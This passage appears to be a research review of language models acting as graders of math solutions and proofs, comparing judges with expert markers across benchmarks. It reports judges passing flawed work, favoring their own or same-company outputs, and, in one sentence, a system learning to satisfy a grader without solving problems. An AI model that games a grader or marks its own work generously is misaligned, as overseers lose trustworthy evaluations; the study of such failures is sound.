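| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 48% | 7% | 12% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 60% | 12% | 13% |
| Human experts | 82% | 96% | 86% |

When either version of GPT-4 reported an error, it was right at least 80 percent of the time. The January version was better at catching errors by a weaker model, Llama 2 70B, and caught 55 to 87 percent of them. Those errors were probably more obvious, since the experts caught nearly all of them. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs or different judges did not improve error detection.

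In *ProcessBench*, which uses harder math, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models 3,400 step-by-step solutions and asked them to identify the earliest wrong step or say that there was none. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics produced the answer key. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which the models did not get. The researchers discarded about 30 percent of the solutions because too few annotators agreed.

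The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that does poorly on either gets a low score. GPT-4o averaged 61.9 out of 100, with 79.2 on grade-school problems but only 51.4 and 53.5 on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. The small reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9 and scored above 82 on the hardest set.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested judges on 100 synthetic chains of symbolic reasoning, each with 7 to 10 steps. GPT-4o found the first unsupported step in 16 percent of cases, GPT-5 in 57.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5 percent. Gemini classified 94.1 percent of individual steps correctly. Finding the first error is harder because the judge must also classify every earlier step correctly. If errors are independent, a judge that classifies 94 percent of steps correctly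 will get four in a row right 78 percent of the time.

ProcessBench also shows that a solution can reach the correct final answer despite a mistake in its working. Among solutions with correct final answers, the annotators found such mistakes in 3.5 percent of those to grade-school problems, and in 32 and 52 percent of those in the two Olympiad-level sets. These solutions came from open models of 2024, and stronger models may reach correct answers through faulty working less often. Grading against a key that contains only final answers would miss all of these mistakes, which is why studies of proofs have experts mark the whole argument.

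### Reluctance to reject

In many of these failures, the judge accepts something it should have rejected. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Consensus* with 14 judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Language models had written feedback to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs, and the judges had to decide whether each piece of feedback was valid. Feedback was invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that was not in the student's program. Human experts' verdicts served as the answer key, because there are many good ways to help a student.

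Most of the judges recognized more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback, for a false pass rate above 75 percent. This has little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid.

A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges objected to raised this to 30.9 percent and still kept 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5 percent, but it also rejected about 16 percent of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

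Jain and colleagues call this tendency an agreeableness bias. In MR-GSM8K, however, GPT-4 Turbo leaned the other way, rejecting most wrong solutions but also 30.5 percent of the correct ones. The prompt may be partly responsible, since Zeng and colleagues asked the model to look for "misunderstandings that led to the incorrect solution" before it had decided whether the solution was incorrect. When they added three worked examples, two of them with correct solutions, GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 17 percent of the correct solutions but also caught fewer of the wrong ones (84.2 percent).

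A judge's leniency depends partly on its instructions, but it is less clear how far instructions can correct it. Kamoi and colleagues asked judges either to detect errors or to evaluate whether the response was valid, and found that such changes had very little effect on how many errors the strongest models caught. A prompt that makes a judge stricter may also just replace false passes with false fails. A study has to report the rates of both to show that the judge has become better at telling sound work from flawed work.

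### Inability and deference

One explanation for the false passes is that the judge can't solve the problem, so it has nothing to check the candidate solution against. Another is that it could solve the problem but defers to the text it is reading.

Giving a judge its own separately written answer helps to show whether it fails only because it cannot solve the question, since the answer adds no knowledge that the judge lacked. If inability were the only cause, the answer should make little difference. Yet it cut GPT-4's failures from 14 to 3 in the ten-question test. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, it raised GPT-4o's kappa on pairs from 0.51 to 0.78 for questions that GPT-4o could answer. Part of the gain in kappa may be artificial, because some of the responses being judged were GPT-4o's own and would have resembled the answer it was given.

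A model's inability to solve a question clearly affects its judging too. On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa on pairs reached 0.80 only when it was given a reference answer from an outside source. The close match between accuracy at judging and accuracy at solving on JudgeBench also suggests this, although the test's questions were chosen because GPT-4o answered them sometimes correctly and sometimes wrongly.

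*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) offers more direct evidence that judges respond to something other than the mathematics. Eight models judged answers to math problems from three datasets, and they tended to choose the better model's answer even when it was wrong. Checking the steps would not lead a judge to do that. Simple features of the language, such as short sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, predicted 70 percent of the verdicts. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts. Better models may write differently and also be right more often, so even the verdicts of a judge that checked every step would be somewhat predictable.

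"Deference" may also be too strong a word for some of these cases. A judge can accept the same wrong answer because it skipped the calculation or because it did the calculation but was swayed by the candidate. The best evidence that candidates sway the judge is that GPT-4 reproduced their mistakes when told to solve the problem first, but this comes from a very small test of a model that is no longer available. Reasoning models make fewer errors of both kinds, but these studies don't establish whether that is because they can solve more problems or because they check more carefully.

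The two explanations call for different remedies. Having the judge solve the problem in a separate call takes little extra computation and should reduce deference, but it doesn't help with problems the judge solves incorrectly. Those problems need a correct reference answer from another source, and the judge's output does not reliably show which problems they are.

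## Mathematical proofs marked by experts and by models

Most proofs have no answer key, so researchers ask mathematicians to mark them and compare the model's marks with theirs. How closely the marks agree depends mainly on what the model has to decide. Recent models rarely make mistakes when they only have to compare a final answer with the correct one. They are less reliable when they have to decide whether a whole proof is correct, and least reliable when they have to give partial credit.

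### Matching a final answer

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, three tests that Google DeepMind built at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics competition for high-school students. One test has 400 problems with short answers. A program that compares text would reject "all real numbers except −4" if the answer key has "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)", so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the answers. They instructed it to ignore the reasoning and to try to prove the two answers equivalent before deciding that they differ.

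Experts checked this judge's verdicts on 800 solutions and found nine errors. It had accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones. The task doesn't require a leading model. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT OSS 20B, a small open model, gave the same verdict on 99.25 percent of 2,000 answers.

As ProcessBench showed, a solution can reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. One IMO-Bench problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried straight lines of the form g(x) = ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and said this was the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 never ruled out functions that are not straight lines. Luong and colleagues note that this solution would earn few or no points in a competition.

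Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often a correct final answer comes with an invalid proof. They collected solutions with correct final answers to problems from four 2025 competitions and had experts mark the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had done about equally well on final answers, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent. Only 59.5 percent of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

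### Correct or incorrect

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. Thirteen experts marked the proofs as correct or incorrect and gave a short written reason for each mark. All had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. For most of the project, they saw a model-written list of possible flaws in each proof.

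Two experts independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of these. If their errors are independent, this implies an error rate of about 5 percent per expert. Most disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked an error.

The researchers then tested judges on 292 of the proofs. Only 36 percent of these were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would score 64 percent.

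| Judge | One attempt | Majority of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |

GPT-4.1, the only member of the GPT-4 family in the test, did no better than a judge that rejects every proof. The reasoning models did far better, and Dekoninck and colleagues concluded that language models can judge proofs at a human level.

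That conclusion relies on comparing GPT-5's 89.3 percent with the experts' 90.4 percent, but the two figures come from different sets of proofs. The experts' figure covers all the proofs in the corpus that two experts marked. Roughly a fifth of these probably date from a pilot phase, when the marking guidelines were still changing. GPT-5's figure covers the test proofs, which come from only one of the corpus's four parts. Dekoninck and colleagues think the difference between the sets hardly matters, and the gap of about one percentage point is well within the margin of error anyway.

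The 89.3 percent also measures agreement with experts who sometimes make mistakes. GPT-5's error rate would be about 6 percent if its errors were independent of theirs, and about 16 percent if it made every error they made in addition to others.

All of the four models compared except Qwen3 had more trouble judging their own proofs than those of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6 percent of o3's proofs correctly but only 79.4 percent of its own. For o3, the figure was 76.9 percent on its own proofs and at least 84.8 percent on those of the other models. JudgeBench found a similar weakness when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged its own answers.

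GPT-5's accuracy fell to 83.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 70.9 percent on 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Dekoninck and colleagues also trained a small model on the corpus of expert verdicts. Its accuracy rose from 70.7 to 83.8 percent on the main test, but only from 72.1 to 75.0 percent on the unfamiliar Putnam material.

Results from 2026 suggest that near-human accuracy on competition problems does not extend to more advanced mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4 percent of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9 percent of invalid ones. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer of the valid proofs (66.9 percent) but rejected more of the invalid ones (65.0 percent). *QEDBench* (2026) also found that several recent models marked university-level proofs too generously.

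AdvancedMathBench also checked whether judges gave the same reasons as experts and located the same errors. GPT-5.2 reached the right verdict on 65.0 percent of the invalid proofs, but its explanation also matched the experts' analysis on only 50.8 percent.

Some researchers nevertheless let model judges make the final decision on research-level proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test in theoretical computer science, counts a proof as correct if at least two of three GPT-5.5 votes accept it, and supports this method by citing comparisons of judges with experts. One author reviewed ten of the accepted proofs, but even if all ten were sound, so small a sample could not rule out that a quarter of the accepted proofs are flawed. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the same proofs, but this is a weak safeguard if it accepted as many invalid proofs as it did in AdvancedMathBench.

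Others still pay experts to mark proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) describes graders who met at Harvard for two days to mark AI solutions to research problems. They treated a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, a common standard at mathematics journals. Some proofs were borderline, so even a yes-or-no verdict involves some judgment about how much an author may leave out.

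### Averages and single proofs

Olympiad graders mark each solution from 0 to 7. A judge that awards partial credit has to find the errors and decide how much of the argument still holds.

IMO-Bench seems to give two very different results on how well models mark proofs. Its second test has 60 proof problems, half basic and half advanced. The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the problem, the candidate solution, a reference solution and a rubric for that problem, and awards 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. Luong and colleagues used it to mark the work of 14 models that experts had also marked. The judge's average scores for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

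In the third test, judges grade 1,000 single proofs as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best judge, o3, gave the same grade as the experts for 54.0 percent of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3 percent. Random guessing would match the experts about 25 percent of the time, since the four grades are roughly equally common.

Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the contrast. The high correlations are between averages over 30 problems, in which errors on individual proofs partly cancel out. The judges of single proofs also saw neither a reference solution nor a rubric.

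Averaging could produce such high correlations even if the judge were quite inaccurate on individual proofs. On the advanced problems, the experts' average scores for the 14 models ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 points out of 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the judge's mark for each proof were off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging over 30 problems would reduce the standard deviation of the error to 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. The correlation with the experts would still be about 0.95. It would not fall if the judge were also too lenient by the same amount on every proof.

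The variety of the models also helps, since models that differ greatly are easier to rank. When Google compared the judge with experts on 170 of its internal systems, the correlation was 0.87, perhaps because these systems were more alike.

To measure how much the reference and rubric contribute, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same proofs with and without them in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They inserted errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), producing 48 candidate solutions that two experts marked from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, in which a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

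On average, the reference and rubric raised the judges' agreement with the experts by 0.06. No judge's agreement with the experts was above 0.53 without them or reached 0.70 with them, while the two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. If this small set is typical, averaging explains more of the gap between IMO-Bench's two results than the extra material does.

Experts often disagree about the exact mark too, so the 54 percent is less poor than it looks. Ospanov and colleagues' experts gave identical marks to 58 percent of the solutions, and marks within one point of each other to 85 percent. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded solutions to research-level problems on a four-step scale. Pairs of graders chose the same step in 56.2 percent of cases and were at most one step apart in 89.6 percent.

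These figures are only a rough guide to IMO-Bench, because its 1,000 proofs include an unusually large share with middling scores. Luong and colleagues report that the great majority of solutions in real competitions receive either 0 to 2 points or 5 to 7.

### Errors in single marks

Judges go wrong most often on partly or almost correct proofs. *Hyperagents* (2026) examined the IMO-Bench judge's marks on single proofs. The judge marked about 92 percent of the correct proofs as correct, but it also marked 98 almost correct proofs as correct and 137 partly correct proofs as incorrect. *RefGrader* reports a similar weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reliably flagged incorrect solutions but was less reliable at assigning partial credit.

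The judge's written explanation may not reveal such a mistake. In one IMO-Bench problem, four positive numbers satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. A candidate solution combined this with a standard inequality, x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4), and concluded that 8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt. This doesn't follow, because knowing that twice the sum is at least as large as each of these two quantities doesn't establish which of them is larger. If x is 100 and the other numbers are 1, the condition holds, since 206 ≥ 100, but the conclusion is false, since 8(xyzt)^(1/4) is about 25 and xyzt is 100.

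The experts gave this solution 0 out of 7. Under the heading "Step-by-Step Verification", the judge rightly wrote that the solution had applied the standard inequality correctly, but then repeated the false step as if it followed. A reader who skimmed this would think the judge had checked the algebra.

The judge can also be too harsh. One solution to a geometry problem used an approach that the reference and rubric did not cover. Its main lemma left out a necessary condition, which made the lemma false as written but was easy to fix. The experts gave the solution 6 points because the rest was complete. The judge gave it 0 and called the argument "fundamentally flawed". The judge correctly identified the false lemma in its explanation, so it and the experts disagreed about how many points to deduct for the error.

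Judges do better if they only have to decide whether a proof deserves at least 6 points. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges 200 of the IMO-Bench proofs along with reference solutions. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 85.5 percent of the proofs (kappa 0.68) and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0 percent (kappa about 0.65). A judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts on 71.5 percent.

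Grayzel also ran three cheaper open models on all 1,000 proofs. The way their votes are combined matters a good deal:

| Rule for passing a proof | Agreement | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three judges pass it | 86.3% | 16% | 9% |
| All three judges pass it | 87.9% | 7% | 22% |

The two rules produce almost the same agreement, but the second is clearly better for a researcher who wants to avoid accepting flawed proofs. Under that rule, the judges still passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed. The experts had given 32 of these a 4 or a 5, but the judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. The closest scores available for a mostly right proof were 1, which seems too low, and 6, which counts as a pass.

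Some of the other disputes may have no clear answer. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 mark 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decisions often depended on a technical question, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

### Systematic generosity

Averaging does not help if a judge keeps making the same kind of error. The clearest example is *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), in which eleven reasoning models attempted the six USAMO problems of 2025 four times each. Two experts marked every solution. Three judges then marked the same solutions using a marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample evaluation. The table shows average totals out of 42 for five of the eleven models.

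| Model that wrote the solutions | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

When o3-mini marked its own solutions, it gave them about 22 times as many points as the experts did. The ratio is large partly because the experts gave almost no points, but the difference was still 18.6 points, or about 3 per problem. The model judges often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning.

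The judges' averages were also a poor guide to which models were better. Across all eleven models, their correlation with the experts' averages works out at about 0.18 for o3-mini, 0.29 for Claude 3.7 and 0.65 for o4-mini. The judges had a reference and a rubric, and each average covers 24 solutions, so the two advantages behind the IMO-Bench correlations were not enough to produce a reliable ranking here.

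One reason is that the judges graded some models more generously than others. o3-mini gave its highest average score to QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, while the experts gave QwQ one of their lowest. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for o3-mini to follow. o4-mini's scores were closest to the experts' overall, but it favored solutions from OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3 percent more points after allowing for the experts' marks.

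The Open Proof Corpus, which involved several of the same researchers, reached a much more favorable conclusion a few months later. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the difference to newer judges, more problems, clearer prompts and the easier task of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The solutions probably matter too, since nearly all the USAMO ones deserved close to zero and a generous judge had many chances to award too much.

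Newer judges still tend to give marks that are too high, though by less. Ospanov and colleagues tested four on the same six problems, with a reference and rubric. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 2.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. They had each judge mark every solution 16 times and kept the most common mark, which raised agreement by only about 5 percent compared with marking once.

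A different procedure helped more, in which the model wrote a defense of each of the eight possible marks and then rated how fair these defenses were over several rounds. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's excess from 1.4 points to 0.3 and raised its quadratic weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, still below the experts' 0.76. The method needs a reference solution and a rubric.

Even researchers who use automatic marks to develop new systems keep expert marks as the standard. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used the IMO-Bench judge for most of its results but had experts mark one full run for each of two models. It recommends treating a gap between the two sets of marks as a possible sign that a system has learned to satisfy a grader without solving the problem. For the 2026 IMO, *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) dropped partial credit and gave a solution 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any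 essential step was unproved. Each solution was checked by a different model from the one that wrote it, and three former IMO medalists reviewed the checks.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is checked by a small program called the kernel, so it does not need a judge to decide whether it is correct. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however long the proof is. *ProofVMM* (2026), in its work on auditing such proofs, cites a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026.

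The kernel cannot check whether the theorem written in Lean is the one that people meant. For example, Lean would reject the flawed Solution A, which used the same letter for both odd numbers, as a proof that the sum of any two odd integers is even. But if someone used the same letter for both numbers in the theorem itself, Lean would accept the proof, because adding an odd number to itself gives an even number.

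Researchers sometimes ask a judge to look for mismatches between a problem in words and its Lean version. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both versions and told them to check for changes such as missing assumptions or altered definitions. The judges could answer that they were uncertain.

Translating a whole proof into Lean can also cause false fails. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs this way. Experts found 56 of 137 proofs fully correct, but the system marked 11 of these as wrong and 4 as incomplete, a false fail rate of 27 percent.

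Once Lean has confirmed that a proof is correct, a judge can still assess its quality. *Proof-Refactor* (2026), for example, takes only proofs that have passed Lean's check and scores them on qualities such as structure, reuse and readability. These qualities matter because other people build on Lean proofs. Volunteers review every contribution to Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean, and often send back correct proofs for revision.

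*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) used those reviews to test six judges on 218 pairs of proofs. Each pair contains a contributor's first version and the version that Mathlib finally accepted. The judge scores each version separately, with no indication that the other exists. It gives 1 to 10 points for each of five qualities, including clear structure and good use of existing Mathlib results, and it can search the library as it stood at the time. A judge agrees with the reviewers if it gives the accepted version a higher total.

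Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the reviewers on 80.8 percent of the pairs, Gemini 3.7 Flash on 75.2 percent and the weakest judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 63.5 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Caldwell also used Claude Sonnet 5 to find contributions whose first and final versions differed significantly, and this choice of pairs may partly explain its lead. The accepted versions are public, so some judges may have been trained on them.

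The verdicts were also unstable. When Caldwell reran a judge on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. In one experiment on judge design, a difference looked statistically significant in one run (p = 0.006) but not in another (p = 0.34). A single run is therefore weak evidence that one judge or design is better than another.

Some of the explanations are easy to check. In one pair, the first version rebuilt a result that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted version replaced that work with a single line. All six judges gave the first version a lower score in every run. The judge searched the library, found the existing result and quoted its statement in the explanation, so a reviewer can confirm the criticism by looking it up.

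## What rubrics and reference solutions change

Many studies give the judge a reference solution, a rubric or both without testing whether they help, but a few have run the same judges on the same proofs with and without them.

### A rubric for one problem

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes a typical olympiad-style rubric for a problem from the 2025 USAMO. In the problem, P is a polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0, and for some k < n, every real factor of P of degree k has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

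The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. It first reduces the problem to the case n = k + 1. Removing one root at a time then gives n polynomials, each with a zero coefficient somewhere in the middle. There are only n − 2 middle positions, so two of these polynomials must have a zero in the same position. The rest of the proof follows from this, and the rubric divides the points as follows:

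| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Show that two of the polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that removing both roots leaves a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots | 2 |

The rubric also caps a solution with a flawed final step at 5 points and one that stops after the second step at 3. It deducts 1 point for a minor gap and gives no points for naming theorems or checking examples.

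Suppose a candidate solution completes the first three steps, but concludes that the coefficients b and c are both zero from r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0 without mentioning that r₁ and r₂ are different. If they were equal, b would not have to be zero. For the final step, the solution gives only the example x³ + 1, which has two zero coefficients in a row and two nonreal roots. A judge that follows the rubric gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 points for the four steps and subtracts 1 for the missing remark, for a total of 4 out of 7. Without the rubric, the judge would have to decide whether to deduct two points or nearly all of them for the unproved final step.

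Without a reference solution or rubric, OpenAI's o3 judged a proof for a 2022 Putnam problem "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With both, it gave the same proof 1 point, because the proof relied on an inequality that does not always hold. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs whose marks differed most between the two conditions and found that 80 percent were sophisticated in presentation but had fundamental logical errors.

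### Reference, rubric or both

Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. Six judges then marked proofs while given four different levels of help. The table shows how many points their marks differed from the experts' on average.

| Judge | No help | Reference only | Rubric only | Both |
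|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A reference solution and a rubric each reduced every judge's error, and the rubric reduced it more. But GPT-4o with a rubric was still slightly less accurate than o3 with neither.

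Giving the judges a reference solution as well as the rubric improved only o3's accuracy, and most of the differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error. The effect on generosity was more consistent: the reference raised each of the six judges' average marks by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This corrected o3, which had been about 0.4 points too strict. GPT-4o was already 1 point too generous with the rubric alone, and the reference increased this to 1.8 points.

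A rubric and reference solution made o3 stricter on weak proofs and more generous on strong ones. Without either, it gave weak proofs (0 to 2 points from the experts) 1.7 points more than it did with both, and strong proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points less. Ma and colleagues suggest that a judge without a reference or rubric has trouble telling how much progress a proof has made.

GPT-4o was especially inaccurate when grading proofs by two small models. Most of these proofs deserved 0, and the experts gave them about 0.85 points on average, so a judge that gave every proof 0 would have been off by about 0.85. GPT-4o was off by 2.46 points even with a reference solution and a rubric, while o3 was off by 0.49.

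The rubric may help partly because the experts used the same rubrics when marking, although they could also give credit for other valid approaches. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 the reference with newly generated rubrics that the experts had not used. Its average error was between 1.16 and 1.20 points, compared with 0.96 with the original rubrics and 1.33 with the reference alone. The new rubrics therefore kept less than half of the improvement, though the differences are small enough that this is a rough estimate. A teacher who gives a judge the rubric used for human marking can hope for the larger improvement, while someone who generates a rubric afterwards to predict independent expert marks should expect less.

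Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the original rubrics from the reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85 percent of them reasonable and of high quality. During the method's development, the experts complained that many rubrics gave points for merely stating a lemma. The rubrics also tended to reward the steps of the official solution. On one problem, a human-written rubric gave partial credit based on how strong a bound the student had proved, which is fairer to a student who uses a different approach.

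Ma and colleagues also examined the errors of their best system, which runs o3 several times with both documents. It sometimes gave high marks to solutions that followed the rubric's structure but relied on a false central claim. It could also penalize the same flaw twice, withholding points for several steps and then deducting more for a major error. In one geometry solution, it treated all the later angle relations as unproved because of a mislabeled point. It scored 10.8 percent of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2 percent more than a point too low.

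The best instructions for using a rubric depended on the judge. o3 was more accurate when it was allowed to give equal credit for valid alternatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did slightly better when told to follow the rubric literally, which made them less generous.

### When a reference makes little difference

Reference solutions had almost no effect on judges' accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus. Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight judges the 292 test proofs with and without the official solutions, and asked them to mark each proof correct or incorrect. With the solutions, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.7, while o3's rose by 2.8. The largest gain was 4.7 points, for a small open model, R1-Qwen3-8B. None of the gains was statistically significant.

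The researchers ran this comparison to find out whether judges might benefit from having seen the official solutions during training. If giving a judge the solution barely helps, remembering it can't help much either. But the comparison is not a very sensitive test of reference solutions. o3's gain amounts to about eight proofs, and the comparison could easily miss a real improvement of two or three points.

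The result still contrasts sharply with the ten-question test of 2023, in which a reference answer prevented most of GPT-4's failures. One likely reason is that the 2023 questions had definite answers, so GPT-4 could spot a wrong solution by comparing its answer with the reference. A proof problem often states the conclusion in the question. The reference shows one way to reach it, but the judge still has to find the step where the candidate's argument goes wrong, and that argument may be completely different from the reference.

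The judges have also changed. Most of the newer ones are reasoning models, and a reference adds less when the judge can work out much of it alone. Krumdick and colleagues found that human references helped GPT-4o most on questions it had answered wrongly, which fits this explanation.

Neither reason explains why references helped o3 and GPT-5, both reasoning models, mark proofs in the study by Ma and colleagues. Those judges had to award partial credit, and a complete proof makes it easier to see how much of an unfinished one is missing. Pass-or-fail marking does not require this. The two studies also used different proofs and prompts, so the type of mark may not be the only cause.

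### Whether judges follow the rubric

*QEDBench* compares judges under two rubrics. It has 272 problems from ten areas of university mathematics, and five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for them. Forty-eight expert markers spent over 1,000 hours on the project. They scored the proofs on a six-step scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass, and passed 67.7 percent.

Seven judges marked the proofs with each rubric. The expert rubric accepts standard graduate-level theorems and lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course rubric is stricter and penalizes advanced theorems that a student has not derived. The table shows the error rates of three judges, measured against the experts' verdicts. Two of the false fail rates, marked "about", are calculated from the judges' overall pass rates.

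| Judge | False pass, expert rubric | False pass, course rubric | False fail, expert rubric | False fail, course rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 34.4% | about 9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 35.1% | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 72.1% | about 2% | 3.4% |

GPT-5.2 Pro was the closest to the experts overall, but it still passed more than a third of the proofs they had failed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2 percent was closer to the experts' rate than GPT-5.2 Pro's 74.1 percent, but only because DeepSeek-V3 failed more of the sound proofs, which offset its false passes.

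The direction of the errors depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were too strict by about 0.15. *QEDBench* suggests that experts accept unstated steps in a standard calculation, while these judges require them to be written out. Some fields have few problems, so the individual figures are uncertain. A single correction for leniency would still make the scores in some fields less accurate.

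GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation with the experts' scores of 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric. *QEDBench* calls this "rubric insensitivity" and concludes that the model's own standard for a correct proof largely overrides its instructions.

The correlations are weak evidence for this, because the experts marked only with the expert rubric. A judge that followed the course rubric perfectly would disagree with them whenever a proof relied on a forbidden theorem. Those disagreements could lower its correlation with the experts, so we should not expect following the course rubric to raise it.

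We would also expect a small change if the two rubrics usually lead to the same score. In one published example, about finding a path through a graph, both rubrics require essentially the same proof by induction and have similar penalties for similar gaps. They differ mainly on advanced methods, which many candidates may not have used.

The judges' average scores fell for all five proof-writing models under the stricter rubric. The average fell from 0.957 to 0.926 for proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 0.883 to 0.866 for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three judges in the table passed fewer flawed proofs and failed more sound ones, although some of those extra failures may have been correct under the course rubric. We can't tell from these data whether the scores fell far enough, because that would require experts to mark the same proofs with the course rubric too.

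*QEDBench* argues that the experts often enforced course-level rigor anyway. If so, the stricter rubric should have brought the judges' scores closer to theirs. But the paper's examples include a proof that wrongly assumed a graph was finite and another that ignored the need for a graph to be connected. Both are mathematical errors that would lose points under either rubric.

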